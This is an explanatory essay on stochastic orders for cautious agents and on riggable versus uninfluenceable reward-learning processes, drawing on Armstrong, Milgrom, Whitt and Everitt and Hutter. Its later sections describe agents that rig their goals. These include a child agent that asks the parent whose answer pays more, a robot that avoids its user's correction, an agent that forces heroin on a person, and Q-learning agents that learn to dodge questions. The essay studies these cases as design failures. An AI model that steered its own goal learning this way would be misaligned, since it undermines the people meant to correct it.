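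Suppose the cautious agent assigns levels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the reference agent assigns them (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The cautious agent gives 0.8 to level 2 or above, compared with 0.6 for the reference agent, and both give 0.4 to level 3, so the cautious agent's belief dominates. Both agents then hear the true answer to one question about whether the level is a particular one. A "yes" makes them both certain of that level, so their beliefs can differ only after a "no".

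| Evidence | Cautious agent | Reference agent | Mean level, cautious | Mean level, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| "Is it 3?" No | (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| "Is it 2?" No | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| "Is it 1?" No | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) | 2.5 | 2.67 |

The answer to "is it 3?" never reverses the order, but a "no" to "is it 1?" does. The cautious agent had moved probability from level 1 to level 2, so once level 1 is ruled out, it has more probability on level 2 than the reference agent and less on level 3. Suppose a precaution costs 6 and prevents a loss of 10 that occurs only at level 3. An agent takes it if its probability for level 3 is above 0.6. After the "no", the reference agent takes the precaution and the cautious agent does not. This happens whenever the true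 level is 2 or 3, the levels where caution matters most.

Weaker evidence can also break the dominance. For these two priors, this happens whenever the evidence is possible at level 3 and more probable at level 2 than at level 1. For example, a warning light might come on with probability 0.4 at level 1 and 0.5 at levels 2 and 3. When the light comes on, the cautious agent still has the higher mean (2.25 against 2.09), but it gives level 3 a slightly lower probability than the reference agent does (0.42 against 0.43).

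An agent that picks its questions can therefore determine whether the designer's ordering holds. The ordering survives if the agent asks for the exact level, because both agents then become certain, but it can reverse if the agent asks only whether the level is 1 and then stops. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) contains a similar three-level case, from which Krishnamurthy concludes that first-order dominance is too weak for comparing agents that update as they go.

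### The likelihood-ratio order

The likelihood-ratio order is stronger and avoids the problem. A belief *p* is above a belief *q* in this order if the ratio *p*(*j*)/*q*(*j*) never falls as the level *j* rises. To avoid dividing by zero, one can write this as *p*(*i*)*q*(*j*) ≤ *p*(*j*)*q*(*i*) whenever *i* < *j*. The ratios for the cautious and reference agents are 0.5, 2 and 1, which rise and then fall, so their beliefs are not in likelihood-ratio order.

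The order implies first-order dominance. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so a rising ratio must be at most 1 at the lower levels and at least 1 at the higher ones. The belief *p* therefore assigns less probability to the lower levels and more to the higher ones.

It also survives any evidence that both agents share. If the evidence *e* has likelihood L(*j*) at level *j*, then

*p*(*j* | *e*) / *q*(*j* | *e*) = [*p*(*j*) L(*j*) / P*ₚ*(*e*)] ÷ [*q*(*j*) L(*j*) / P*_q*(*e*)] = [*p*(*j*) / *q*(*j*)] × [P*_q*(*e*) / P*ₚ*(*e*)].

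The likelihood cancels, and the last factor is the same at every level, so a ratio that rose before the evidence still rises after it. (If L(*j*) is zero, both agents drop that level.)

A designer can use this to repair the cautious prior. Multiplying the reference agent's probabilities by numbers that rise with the level, then rescaling, gives a prior above the reference prior in the likelihood-ratio order. With multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, the reference prior (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). After learning that the level is not 1, an agent with the new prior has a mean of 2.75, compared with 2.67 for the reference agent. After learning that the level is not 3, its mean is 1.5, compared with 1.33.

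A prior that assigns a higher average danger won't necessarily stay more cautious after updating. In *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity*, Dümbgen and Mösching (2022) compare a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 to one with mean 3 and variance 6. The second is wider, so it gives more probability to very low values as well as very high ones, and neither distribution ranks above the other. Two gamma distributions, which allow only positive values, can have the same means and variances as this pair and be in likelihood-ratio order. The shape of a cautious prior therefore matters as well as its average. With only two levels of danger, ordering by average is the same as likelihood-ratio order, so whichever agent gives the worse level more probability still does so after updating.

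The proof holds even when the agent chooses its own evidence. Krishnamurthy discusses controlled sensing, in which a decision maker switches between sensors but cannot affect what it measures, as when a radar changes the direction of its beam. The choice of sensor determines which likelihoods enter the formula, but they cancel whichever sensor is used.

But both agents must update on the same record. Suppose the agent with the prior (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) asks nothing, while the reference agent asks whether the level is 3 and is told "yes". The reference agent is now certain of level 3, while the supposedly more cautious agent still gives it a probability of only 0.6. The guarantee makes an agent at least as cautious as the reference agent would be given the same evidence, but it does not ensure that the agent looks as hard for danger.

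### Why a weaker ordering is not enough

Conversely, if one belief still dominates another after both agents learn that the true level lies in some set, for every set that both consider possible, then the two beliefs are in likelihood-ratio order. Whitt (1980), in *Uniform Conditional Stochastic Order*, proved this equivalence for distributions on a line that are discrete or have densities. Dümbgen and Mösching extend it to all distributions on a line and show that checking intervals is enough.

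To see why, suppose that the ratio *p*/*q* is smaller at a higher level *j* than at level *i*. After an agent learns that the level is *i* or *j*, the updated *p* gives *j* less probability than the updated *q* does. In the worked case, the ratio falls from 2 at level 2 to 1 at level 3, and a "no" to "is it level 1?" leaves only those two levels.

A designer who cannot limit the agent's questions has to build in the likelihood-ratio order, because any weaker order will fail after the answer to some question. If the agent can ask only whether the level is 3, first-order dominance is enough for the pair of priors in the worked example.

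These results assume that danger can be measured on a single scale. Whitt (1982), in *Multivariate monotone likelihood ratio and uniform conditional stochastic order*, considers distributions over several features, where the order is guaranteed to survive only certain kinds of evidence. The evidence that works appears to be learning that the features lie in a sublattice. For any two combinations of features in a sublattice, the set also contains the combination that takes the higher value of each feature and the one that takes the lower value of each.

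For example, suppose a cautious agent gives a fire probability 0.9 and a flood probability 0.6, while a reference agent gives each 0.5, and both treat the events as independent. They then learn that exactly one of the two has happened. That evidence is not a sublattice, because it includes "fire only" and "flood only" but excludes "both" and "neither". The cautious agent's probability for a flood drops to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14, while the reference agent's stays at 0.5. Because the cautious agent considered a fire much more likely than a flood, it infers that the event was probably a fire, and it ends up much less worried about a flood than the reference agent is.

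### When a signal is good news under every prior

So far the evidence has been the same and the priors have differed. The economist Paul Milgrom asked when one signal is better news than another whatever the prior. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), he calls a signal *x* more favourable than a signal *y* if, for every prior that leaves some uncertainty, the posterior after *x* strictly dominates the posterior after *y*. He writes θ for the unknown quantity, such as the quality of a product, and *f*(*x* | θ) for the likelihood of the signal. His theorem is that *x* is more favourable than *y* if and only if, for every pair of values θ′ > θ,

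*f*(*x* | θ′) / *f*(*x* | θ) > *f*(*y* | θ′) / *f*(*y* | θ).

The condition is necessary because, under a prior that puts half its probability on θ and half on θ′, the posterior odds equal these ratios. It is sufficient because, under any prior, the posterior after *x* divided by the posterior after *y* is proportional to *f*(*x* | θ)/*f*(*y* | θ), which rises with θ by the condition. The two posteriors are therefore in likelihood-ratio order, so the one after *x* dominates.

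Comparing a signal with a neutral one, which has the same likelihood at every θ, gives an absolute standard for good and bad news. A signal is good news if its likelihood rises with θ and bad news if it falls. For example, a period without a breakdown is good news about a machine's reliability, whatever the prior. If θ measures danger instead of quality, a signal whose likelihood rises with θ makes every agent more cautious.

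The evidence that the level is not 1 has likelihoods of 0, 1 and 1 at levels 1, 2 and 3. Because these never fall as the level rises, the evidence cannot make any agent less cautious. In the worked case, it raised the cautious agent's mean from 2.2 to 2.5 and the reference agent's from 2.0 to 2.67, which reversed their order. This could happen because Milgrom's theorem determines the direction in which each agent moves but not how far.

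The answer that the level is not 2 has likelihoods of 1, 0 and 1, so its effect depends on the prior. It raises the cautious agent's mean to 2.33 and leaves the reference agent's at 2.0. It makes an agent that starts with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) less cautious, lowering its mean from 1.5 to 1.29. A designer who does not know what the agent will believe when it gets this answer cannot predict whether the answer will make it more or less cautious.

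Many common measurements do allow such predictions. If a sensor adds normally distributed noise to the true level, a higher reading is always more alarming than a lower one. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and Karlin and Rubin (1956) built a theory of statistical decisions on it in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*. Milgrom shows that it also covers coarse reports, as long as they give a range. If an agent learns only whether a reading passed a cut-off, "above" will raise its estimate of the danger wherever it puts the cut-off. The choice of cut-off changes only how often the estimate rises and by how much.

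Higher readings are not always evidence of more of what they measure. In one of Milgrom's examples, a venture's profit is the manager's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus either 0 or 1 from luck. A profit of 1.0 can only mean no effort and good luck, while a profit of 0.1 means an effort of 0.1. An agent that ranked managers' effort by profit would put these two cases in the wrong order.

Even with a well-behaved sensor, ranking the possible readings doesn't rank the agent's belief after a reading against its belief before. Męczarski shows in *Stochastic orders in the Bayesian framework* that if the prior and the noise are both normal, neither the prior nor the posterior ever dominates the other, because the posterior is narrower. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the reading is 2. The agent's mean rises to 1, but its probability that the danger exceeds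 4 falls from about 32 in a million to about 11 in a million. An agent whose precautions depend on the probability of extreme danger could therefore relax them after an alarming reading.

Milgrom also considers evidence that someone else selects, using the example of a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Someone reviewing evidence an agent picked could adopt the same rule, but only if they can tell when the agent has left something out.

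### What a reading does to later evidence

Whitt published a closely related result two years before Milgrom, in *A Note on the Influence of the Sample on the Posterior Distribution* (1979). As Męczarski presents it, if the distribution of readings rises with the danger level in the likelihood-ratio order, the posterior rises with the reading in the same order. Later evidence can undo first-order dominance, which Milgrom uses to define favourable news, but it preserves the likelihood-ratio order, so the effect of a higher reading lasts.

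Suppose a sensor reads low, middle or high with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at level 1, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) at level 2 and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) at level 3. Two copies of an agent start with the prior (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) over the levels. One gets a low reading, which gives it a mean level of 1.38, and the other gets a high reading, which gives it a mean of 2.59. If both then learn that the level is not 1, their means become 2.5 and 2.8. No further shared evidence can make the copy with the high reading less cautious than the other.

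This comparison applies to readings from one sensor. An agent that can choose between sensors could pick one that seldom reads high. Whitt's result does not rank a middle reading from one sensor against a middle reading from another, and the agent's likelihoods have to reflect which sensor it used. The two copies may also choose different questions after their first readings, and then they would no longer share the later evidence.

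The danger itself may change between readings. Krishnamurthy shows that the likelihood-ratio order survives such a change for every pair of ordered beliefs only if a higher starting level leads to a higher distribution over next levels, again in the likelihood-ratio order. In his counterexample, levels 1 and 2 swap places. The belief (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) starts above (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) because the ratios of their probabilities, 0.67, 1 and 1.2, rise with the level. After the swap, the ratios are 1, 0.67 and 1.2, so the two beliefs are no longer in order.

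*When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making* (2012) applies the likelihood-ratio order to an agent that is penalized for each measurement and decides how long to wait before the next. If each step of the chain preserves the order, any number of steps does too, so the agent cannot break the order by measuring less often. An agent that can affect how the danger changes may be able to cause steps that don't preserve the order, even if it updates correctly on everything it sees.

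## The case that guarantees fail: rigging what is learned

Rankings that every reward function shares hold whatever evidence the agent chooses, provided that the agent's actions cannot affect which reward function is right. Many natural rules for learning a goal violate that condition. One is "do whatever the owner says when asked", because the owner's answer may depend on when and how the agent asks. Under such a rule, an agent can steer what it ends up valuing, and it may accept a loss under every reward function in its hypothesis space to do so.

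### Cake or death

Armstrong illustrated the problem in 2015 using an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each goal a probability of 0.5 and can either bake one cake or kill three people. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is the right goal, and each death is worth 1 if killing people is. The agent can also ask its programmers first, and it will adopt whichever goal they name.

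If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average. If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1 half the time and cause deaths worth 3 the other half, for an average of 2, so it asks. But a designer can easily make the mistake of having the agent score its future actions by its present probabilities. The cake then counts for only 0.5 and the deaths for 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and the agent causes the deaths without asking. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent that walked around its user and kept collecting rocks had a similar fault.

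The sophisticated version does not depend on that mistake. Suppose the agent works out from earlier observations that the programmers would answer "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, the agent would instead give up some value to have someone confirm that cake was right.

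An agent that treated the answer as evidence about a fixed fact could not get into this position. If it knew that the answer would be "cake", it would already be sure that cake was right. Armstrong's agent knows what the programmers would tell it, but its goal changes only when they tell it. Armstrong therefore proposes a requirement he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the expected future probability of each goal must equal its present probability. Bayes' rule guarantees this for beliefs about a fixed fact, but here the designer has to impose it.

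### Goals that depend on the history

Armstrong and colleagues later turned this into a general theory. The agent tries to do well by whichever reward function its reward-learning process ρ selects, so the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) Σ P(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*(*h*),

where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. The probabilities of histories come from the agent's prior over environments.

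The reward function scores the history, and the history also determines which reward function is used. An agent can therefore raise this value by producing better outcomes or by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy. In a causal diagram, a path of arrows runs from the policy through the history to the reward function. An uninfluenceable process, which only estimates a fact about the environment, has no such path.

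To isolate the agent's influence on its goal, Armstrong and colleagues take the mixture that the agent holds at the end of a history,

*e*(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*,

and average it over the histories that a policy might produce. The process is unriggable if, from every point in every history, this average is the same for all policies. Otherwise it is riggable. With two different reward functions, "unriggable" means that no policy can change the expected probability of either one.

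### One rule and three priors

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it has a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. In world BD, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The names BB, DB and DD follow the same pattern, with the mother's answer first.

The mother answers "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The rule is therefore unriggable when BD and DB are equally probable, as *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out, but it is uninfluenceable only when both have probability zero.

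| Child's prior | Chance that mother answers "banker" | Chance that father does | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four worlds, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | riggable |

With four equally probable worlds, the rule is influenceable because no single career can be the right one in BD. If the mother answers "banker", the child becomes certain of banking. The child may be in BD, so banking would have to be right there. By the same reasoning, if the father answers "doctor", medicine would have to be right in BD too.

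A child who is certain of BD already knows both answers, so it learns nothing by asking, but whom it asks still determines its career.

### Paying to ask the mother

Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function is right. The child is still certain of BD.

| Reward function | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

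Both reward functions rank asking the father above asking the mother. But if the child asks the mother, it adopts the banker's reward function and gets 9, and if it asks the father, it adopts the doctor's and gets 1. It therefore asks the mother, even though every hypothesis ranks asking the father higher.

The ranking still holds in the child's beliefs, because every mixture of the two reward functions values asking the father 1 higher than asking the mother, both before and after the child asks. After asking the mother, the child has the banker's reward function, which values asking the mother at 9 and asking the father at 10. The proof that unanimous rankings survive compares two options under the same weights on the reward functions. Here the weights change with the option, so the child compares the banker's 9 for asking the mother with the doctor's 1 for asking the father.

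The child would accept any penalty below 9, the difference between the two careers' rewards. It doesn't need to be certain of the answers either. If the mother answers "banker" with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.4, asking the mother is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 − 1 = 5.4, and asking the father is worth 4.6. With a penalty of 1, the child asks the mother whenever her chance of answering "banker" exceeds the father's by more than 1/9.

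Rigging can also defeat a guarantee that the agent will ask permission. In a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a reader imagines an agent whose designer has made "ask the human whether to do X" better than "do X" under every reward function. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin. If it gives the heroin without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a reward function that values giving heroin at 5 and asking first at 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a reward function that values these at −1 and 1. The agent compares 5 for giving the heroin with 1 for asking, so it gives the heroin without asking.

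The agent could choose each action by its current mixture and update only after seeing the result. That removes the reward for adopting a convenient goal, but the naive version of the problem returns if the agent plans several steps ahead. A post on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, describes a delivery robot that gives probability 0.6 to its user wanting an item at home and 0.4 to the office. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch and would correct a mistake. By the robot's present mixture, delivering to the home is worth 0.6. Meeting the user first is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, because the robot might then go to the office, which the present mixture values at 0.4. The robot will therefore avoid the user if taking a detour loses less than 0.08 in value.

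### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Armstrong and colleagues call the child's kind of mistake sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ makes this mistake relative to a policy π if, under every reward function the process could select, the best possible result of π′ is worse than the worst of π. They state in Proposition 6 that if a process is unriggable, a policy that maximizes its value never sacrifices reward with certainty.

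The proof uses a threshold for each reward function, set between the worst result of π and the best result of π′. In the child's case, 9.5 works for the banker's function and 0.5 for the doctor's. The value of π is then above its expected threshold, and the value of π′ is below its own. If the process is unriggable, both policies have the same expected mixture of reward functions and therefore the same expected threshold, so π has the higher value. For example, if all four worlds are equally probable, the expected threshold is 5 whichever parent the child asks. Asking the father is worth 5.5 and asking the mother 4.5, so the child asks the father. If the child is certain of BD, the argument fails because the expected threshold is 9.5 for asking the mother but 0.5 for asking the father.

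The proposition covers only losses that are certain. An agent with an unriggable process can still choose a policy that is worse on average under every reward function, sometimes with good reason. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can do nothing, or can learn which of two reward functions is right and maximize that one at the other's expense. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, and acting is worth 1 under the right function and −2 under the wrong one. If each function is equally likely to be right, acting averages −0.5 under each, but it always gains 1 under the one that is right.

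Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make its best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. In a relabelling, a designer replaces the reward functions but keeps the rule for selecting among them. The replacement must respect averages, so that a mixture of old functions becomes the same mixture of new ones. One direction of the theorem follows from Proposition 6, because relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable.

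To prove the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point in a history at which the choice between two actions still changes the expected mixture. They then construct reward functions that all value one of these actions exactly 1 higher than the other. For the child, the new banker's function could value asking the mother at 1 and the father at 2, while the new doctor's function values them at −1 and 0. Asking the mother leads to the banker's function and a reward of 1, and asking the father leads to the doctor's function and a reward of 0. The child therefore asks the mother, even though both functions value asking the father more.

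A designer therefore can't make a riggable process safe just by adding a unanimous ranking, since the proof includes such a ranking and the agent still acts against it. But not every riggable process leads to a sacrifice. If both careers were worth 10, a child who was certain of BD could still choose its career, but would not sacrifice anything to do so. The danger depends on how much easier one goal is than another, which a designer may not know in advance.

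An agent can also rig its goal after doing the work. In *Reward function learning*, a robot can cook pizzas or wash away mud, and a lever sets which task counts. The robot's best policy is to cook two pizzas, then walk to the lever and set it to cooking. The walk produces nothing of value, and a simpler plan scores higher under both reward functions, but setting the lever makes the pizzas count in full.

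### The chess player who prefers to lose

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess after a coin toss. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward if white does not win. Before the toss, it can choose to invert its reward without changing which side it plays. Each reward function has probability 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward and then tries to lose.

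Armstrong noticed the same gap in conservation of expected ethics. Suppose the agent choosing between cake and death can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. At even odds, making the easier one has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells the agent that the right goal is the harder one, it will make one of the right thing, which has a value of 1. The agent therefore avoids the source. Expected ethics is still conserved, because each goal has an expected probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent listens.

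Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement so that the expected probability of each goal must stay the same given any fact, not just overall. The chess player violates this condition because, if the coin lands heads, inverting changes the probability that it wants white to win from 1 to 0. But Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and he thought it might be too strong to be useful unless designers limited the facts it covers.

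An agent can also exploit an unriggable process by choosing its goal at random. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* calls this a kind of artificial learning, which is useful to an agent when real learning is slow or incomplete. Under the earlier pair of reward functions, which give actions *a*, *b* and *c* the values (10, 7, 0) and (0, 7, 10), an undecided agent takes *b*, for 7. If its learning process lets it settle its goal by tossing a coin, it can become certain and take the action worth 10 under its new goal. The expected probability of each reward function remains 1/2. But if a person wants one of the two, the agent will serve that person's goal only half the time, for an average of 5 instead of 7.

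*Reward function learning* gives a similar case, in which a robot can ask an adult with a real opinion or an infant who answers at random, and adopts the goal named by the first person it asks. If the robot considers all combinations of answers equally probable, the learning process is unriggable, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer asking the adult.

### How close unriggable comes to uninfluenceable

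Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Theorem 4 is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct a related uninfluenceable process, though they may need a larger set of environments. Under both processes, the agent expects the same observations and has the same mixture of reward functions after every history, so the best policy is the same.

For the child who considers all four worlds equally probable, let *R*_B be the banker's reward function and *R*_D the doctor's. The construction attaches a reward function to each world:

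- BB gets 3/2 *R*_B − 1/2 *R*_D;
- DD gets 3/2 *R*_D − 1/2 *R*_B;
- BD and DB each get 1/2 *R*_B + 1/2 *R*_D.

If the mother answers "banker", the child gives BB and BD equal probability. The average of their reward functions is *R*_B, which is what the original rule requires.

The functions attached to BB and DD contain negative weights, so they are not mixtures of the originals and may not share their rankings. Suppose *R*_B puts *x* above *y* by 1 and *R*_D puts *x* above *y* by 4. Then 3/2 *R*_B − 1/2 *R*_D puts *y* above *x* by 0.5. The shared ranking returns only when the child averages over the worlds it cannot tell apart.

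The extra environments can even be impossible. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses one parent, and then it sees both answers. The child then knows which of the four worlds it is in, but in BD its career still depends on which parent it chose, so no single reward function fits that world. Armstrong and colleagues add twelve worlds in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written, and they assign probabilities so that these effects cancel out and the child's predictions stay correct.

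Theorem 4 therefore doesn't guarantee that an unriggable process is safe. The chess player's process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and because the best policy is the same for both, the agent still inverts its reward. Even a process that is itself uninfluenceable can be bad. *Reward function learning* gives the examples of finding out what the adult wants and doing the opposite, and of never learning anything.

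*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a simpler, equivalent setup in which a ghost with an opinion about the child's career takes over whichever parent the child asks. The child expects each answer with the same probability as before, but it would respond differently to new information. Finding the ghost's diary would change its expectations of both parents equally. Without a ghost, finding the mother's diary would change its expectations of her alone, and the process would generally become riggable.

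For example, suppose the diary raises the mother's probability of answering "banker" to 0.8, while the father's stays at 0.5. With the penalty of 1, asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 7.2, compared with 5.5 for asking the father. Without the diary, the child would have asked the father, but now it asks the mother, even though both reward functions rank asking the father higher.

The child can use the diary to make a banking career more likely, even without knowing beforehand what the diary contains. Suppose the diary is equally likely to put the mother's probability of answering "banker" at 0.8 or 0.2, while the father's is 0.5. If the child reads the diary and then asks whichever parent is more likely to answer "banker", its chance of becoming a banker rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Its expected belief about the mother's answer doesn't change, because conservation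 of expected evidence applies to facts like that answer. The child's career is not such a fact, since it depends on which parent the child asks. Choosing evidence can therefore shift the career's expected value.

### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child's problem on a 4-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, it keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions.

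They trained the agents by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. There were 36 states, one for each combination of the 12 squares and the agent's 3 possible mixtures. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. For comparison, they trained an agent that takes the mother's answer as the correct goal whether or not it visits her.

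| Prior | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Value by its own goal | Value by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four equally probable | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB and DD equally probable | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

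In BD, the ordinary agent spends five turns on a visit whose result it could predict. If it went straight to the money, it would keep its even mixture and get only 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the direct route is better by 0.4 under both reward functions, so the agent again sacrifices reward with certainty.

In DD, the agent avoids asking because either parent would give it the doctor's reward function. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn it 0.7. By staying uncertain, it can count half the money's value, for a nominal reward of 4.9. Its true reward is −0.1, because the doctor's reward function gives it nothing for the money.

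When all four worlds are equally probable, the process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong goal and gets −0.3. The two cases are equally common, so the true average is 2.45.

The grid is tiny, the values can be worked out by hand, and the mother's answer is correct only because Armstrong and colleagues chose it as the standard. Still, the experiment shows that a standard algorithm can discover these strategies. The agent can learn to avoid a question, or to ask a pointless one, without explicitly planning to manipulate anyone, because Q-learning does not build a model of what the parents will answer.

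### If reward is only evidence of a fixed target

One reply is that a well-designed agent would treat an answer only as evidence about a goal that is already fixed. Suppose one career really is right for the child, with banker and doctor equally likely, and the mother answers "banker" either way. The child then learns nothing from her answer, or from the father's if he always answers "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the child asks the father and the shared ranking holds.

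In the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Rohin Shah defends this approach for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a machine tries to maximize the true reward function, which only a person knows. Because the true function is fixed, an optimal policy must respect conservation of expected evidence, so it cannot include rigging. Shah accepts that rigging can occur if designers train a controller to maximize reward as judged by a separate estimator with a fixed update rule, because the controller may find actions that mislead the estimator. He recommends training a single system to maximize expected reward under its prior, so that the controller never has information that the estimator lacks.

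The same idea appears in the philosophy of mind. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) treats biological reward signals as evidence of an underlying value, much as signals from the retina are evidence of distance. A rational agent that treats reward this way would not stimulate its own reward signal, because that would only produce misleading evidence. But its estimates are sure to approach the truth only if its model is correct and the signals are not systematically misleading. For example, they won't approach the truth if the agent's real target is healthy eating but its reward signal responds to sugar.

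That condition is the main point of disagreement. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without assumptions that connect preferences to behaviour. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, which responds to Shah, gives the example of someone who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot and recommending it to friends. Their behaviour is evidence that they like the dish, unless they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

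Wrong assumptions can lead to behaviour that looks like rigging even when the agent updates correctly. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after receiving some. A machine designed on the assumption that people know what they want and act on it has to account for both facts. It might infer that the person values heroin only if someone forces it on them first. The machine could then force heroin on the person without any conflict between its estimator and its controller.

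It is also hard to define a fixed preference. A person wants food when hungry and not when full, but a single fixed reward function can describe both states. Someone who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a few tries. Gently persuading someone to try strawberries seems acceptable and forcing heroin on them does not, but both change what the person wants, so the designer has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable.

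Shah agrees that these problems are serious and that his model does not solve them, but he does not count them as rigging. An agent that is optimal for his model won't rig its learning relative to the model's prior, although the prior and the update rule may still be bad. This distinction makes little difference to the person who receives the heroin, but it matters to a designer, because making a process unriggable will not correct a false assumption about people.

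### Learning rules that people can change

The fixed-target design works only if the designer gets the link between preferences and behaviour right in advance. A cautious designer would want to let people correct that link later, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". If a correction changes what the agent is trying to achieve, the agent has a reason to influence whether people make it and what it contains.

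The designer could treat each correction as further evidence about the fixed target. That requires assumptions about when people make corrections and how often they are mistaken, and those assumptions may need correcting too. At some point the designer must either leave a rule that nobody can change or let people change the agent's goal directly. Even a simple rule like "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that hold up when the agent looks for loopholes.

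*Reward function learning* reaches a similar conclusion about human feedback in general, because the agent's actions affect the feedback it gets. In the comments, its author adds that people form new preferences when a machine asks about the ones they have. He thinks this is essential because their existing preferences are messy and contradictory, but it also gives the machine a chance to manipulate people.

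A reader replies that this is a serious problem only if the agent models how its actions affect the feedback, because an agent that could not foresee the effect of a leading question would have no reason to ask one. Preventing such foresight may work for an agent that plans with a model its designer can restrict. It is less effective for an agent that learns by trial and error, as the Q-learning agents did, because training can reward a manipulative habit whether or not the agent foresees its effect.

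Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier for people to specify and modify. *Reward function learning* likewise accepts that some rigging may be worth tolerating for other benefits, if researchers can measure and limit it. In the child's example, one such measure is the largest penalty the child will accept to ask the mother, which is 9 times the difference between the parents' chances of answering "banker". A designer can therefore limit the loss by making the parents' answers more alike or the careers closer in value.

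## The case for protection by design

A designer can change the agent but usually can't change what it learns from, for example by making two parents agree or two careers equally rewarding. Some designs forbid any action that would skew what the agent learns. Others leave such actions available but remove the agent's reason to take them, and one makes the agent rank deference above everything it could learn. Most of these designs do more to stop an agent from forging evidence than to control which genuine evidence it looks at.

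### Permitting only consistent actions

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns its goal from a reward signal. It takes one action *a*, which leads to a state *s*. A person judges the state by the true goal and issues a reward, but the agent sees only its sensor's reading. The state includes the condition of the sensor, so the agent's action can tamper with the sensor. They call each candidate goal a utility function *u*, to distinguish it from the reward *r*, which is the sensor's reading.

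The agent has two ways to predict a reward. B(*r* | *s*) is the probability it gives to seeing *r* in state *s*, allowing for anything it has done to the sensor. It also has a prior C(*u*) over utility functions, which implies a second probability:

C(*r* | *s*) = Σ C(*u*), with the sum running over every *u* for which *u*(*s*) = *r*.

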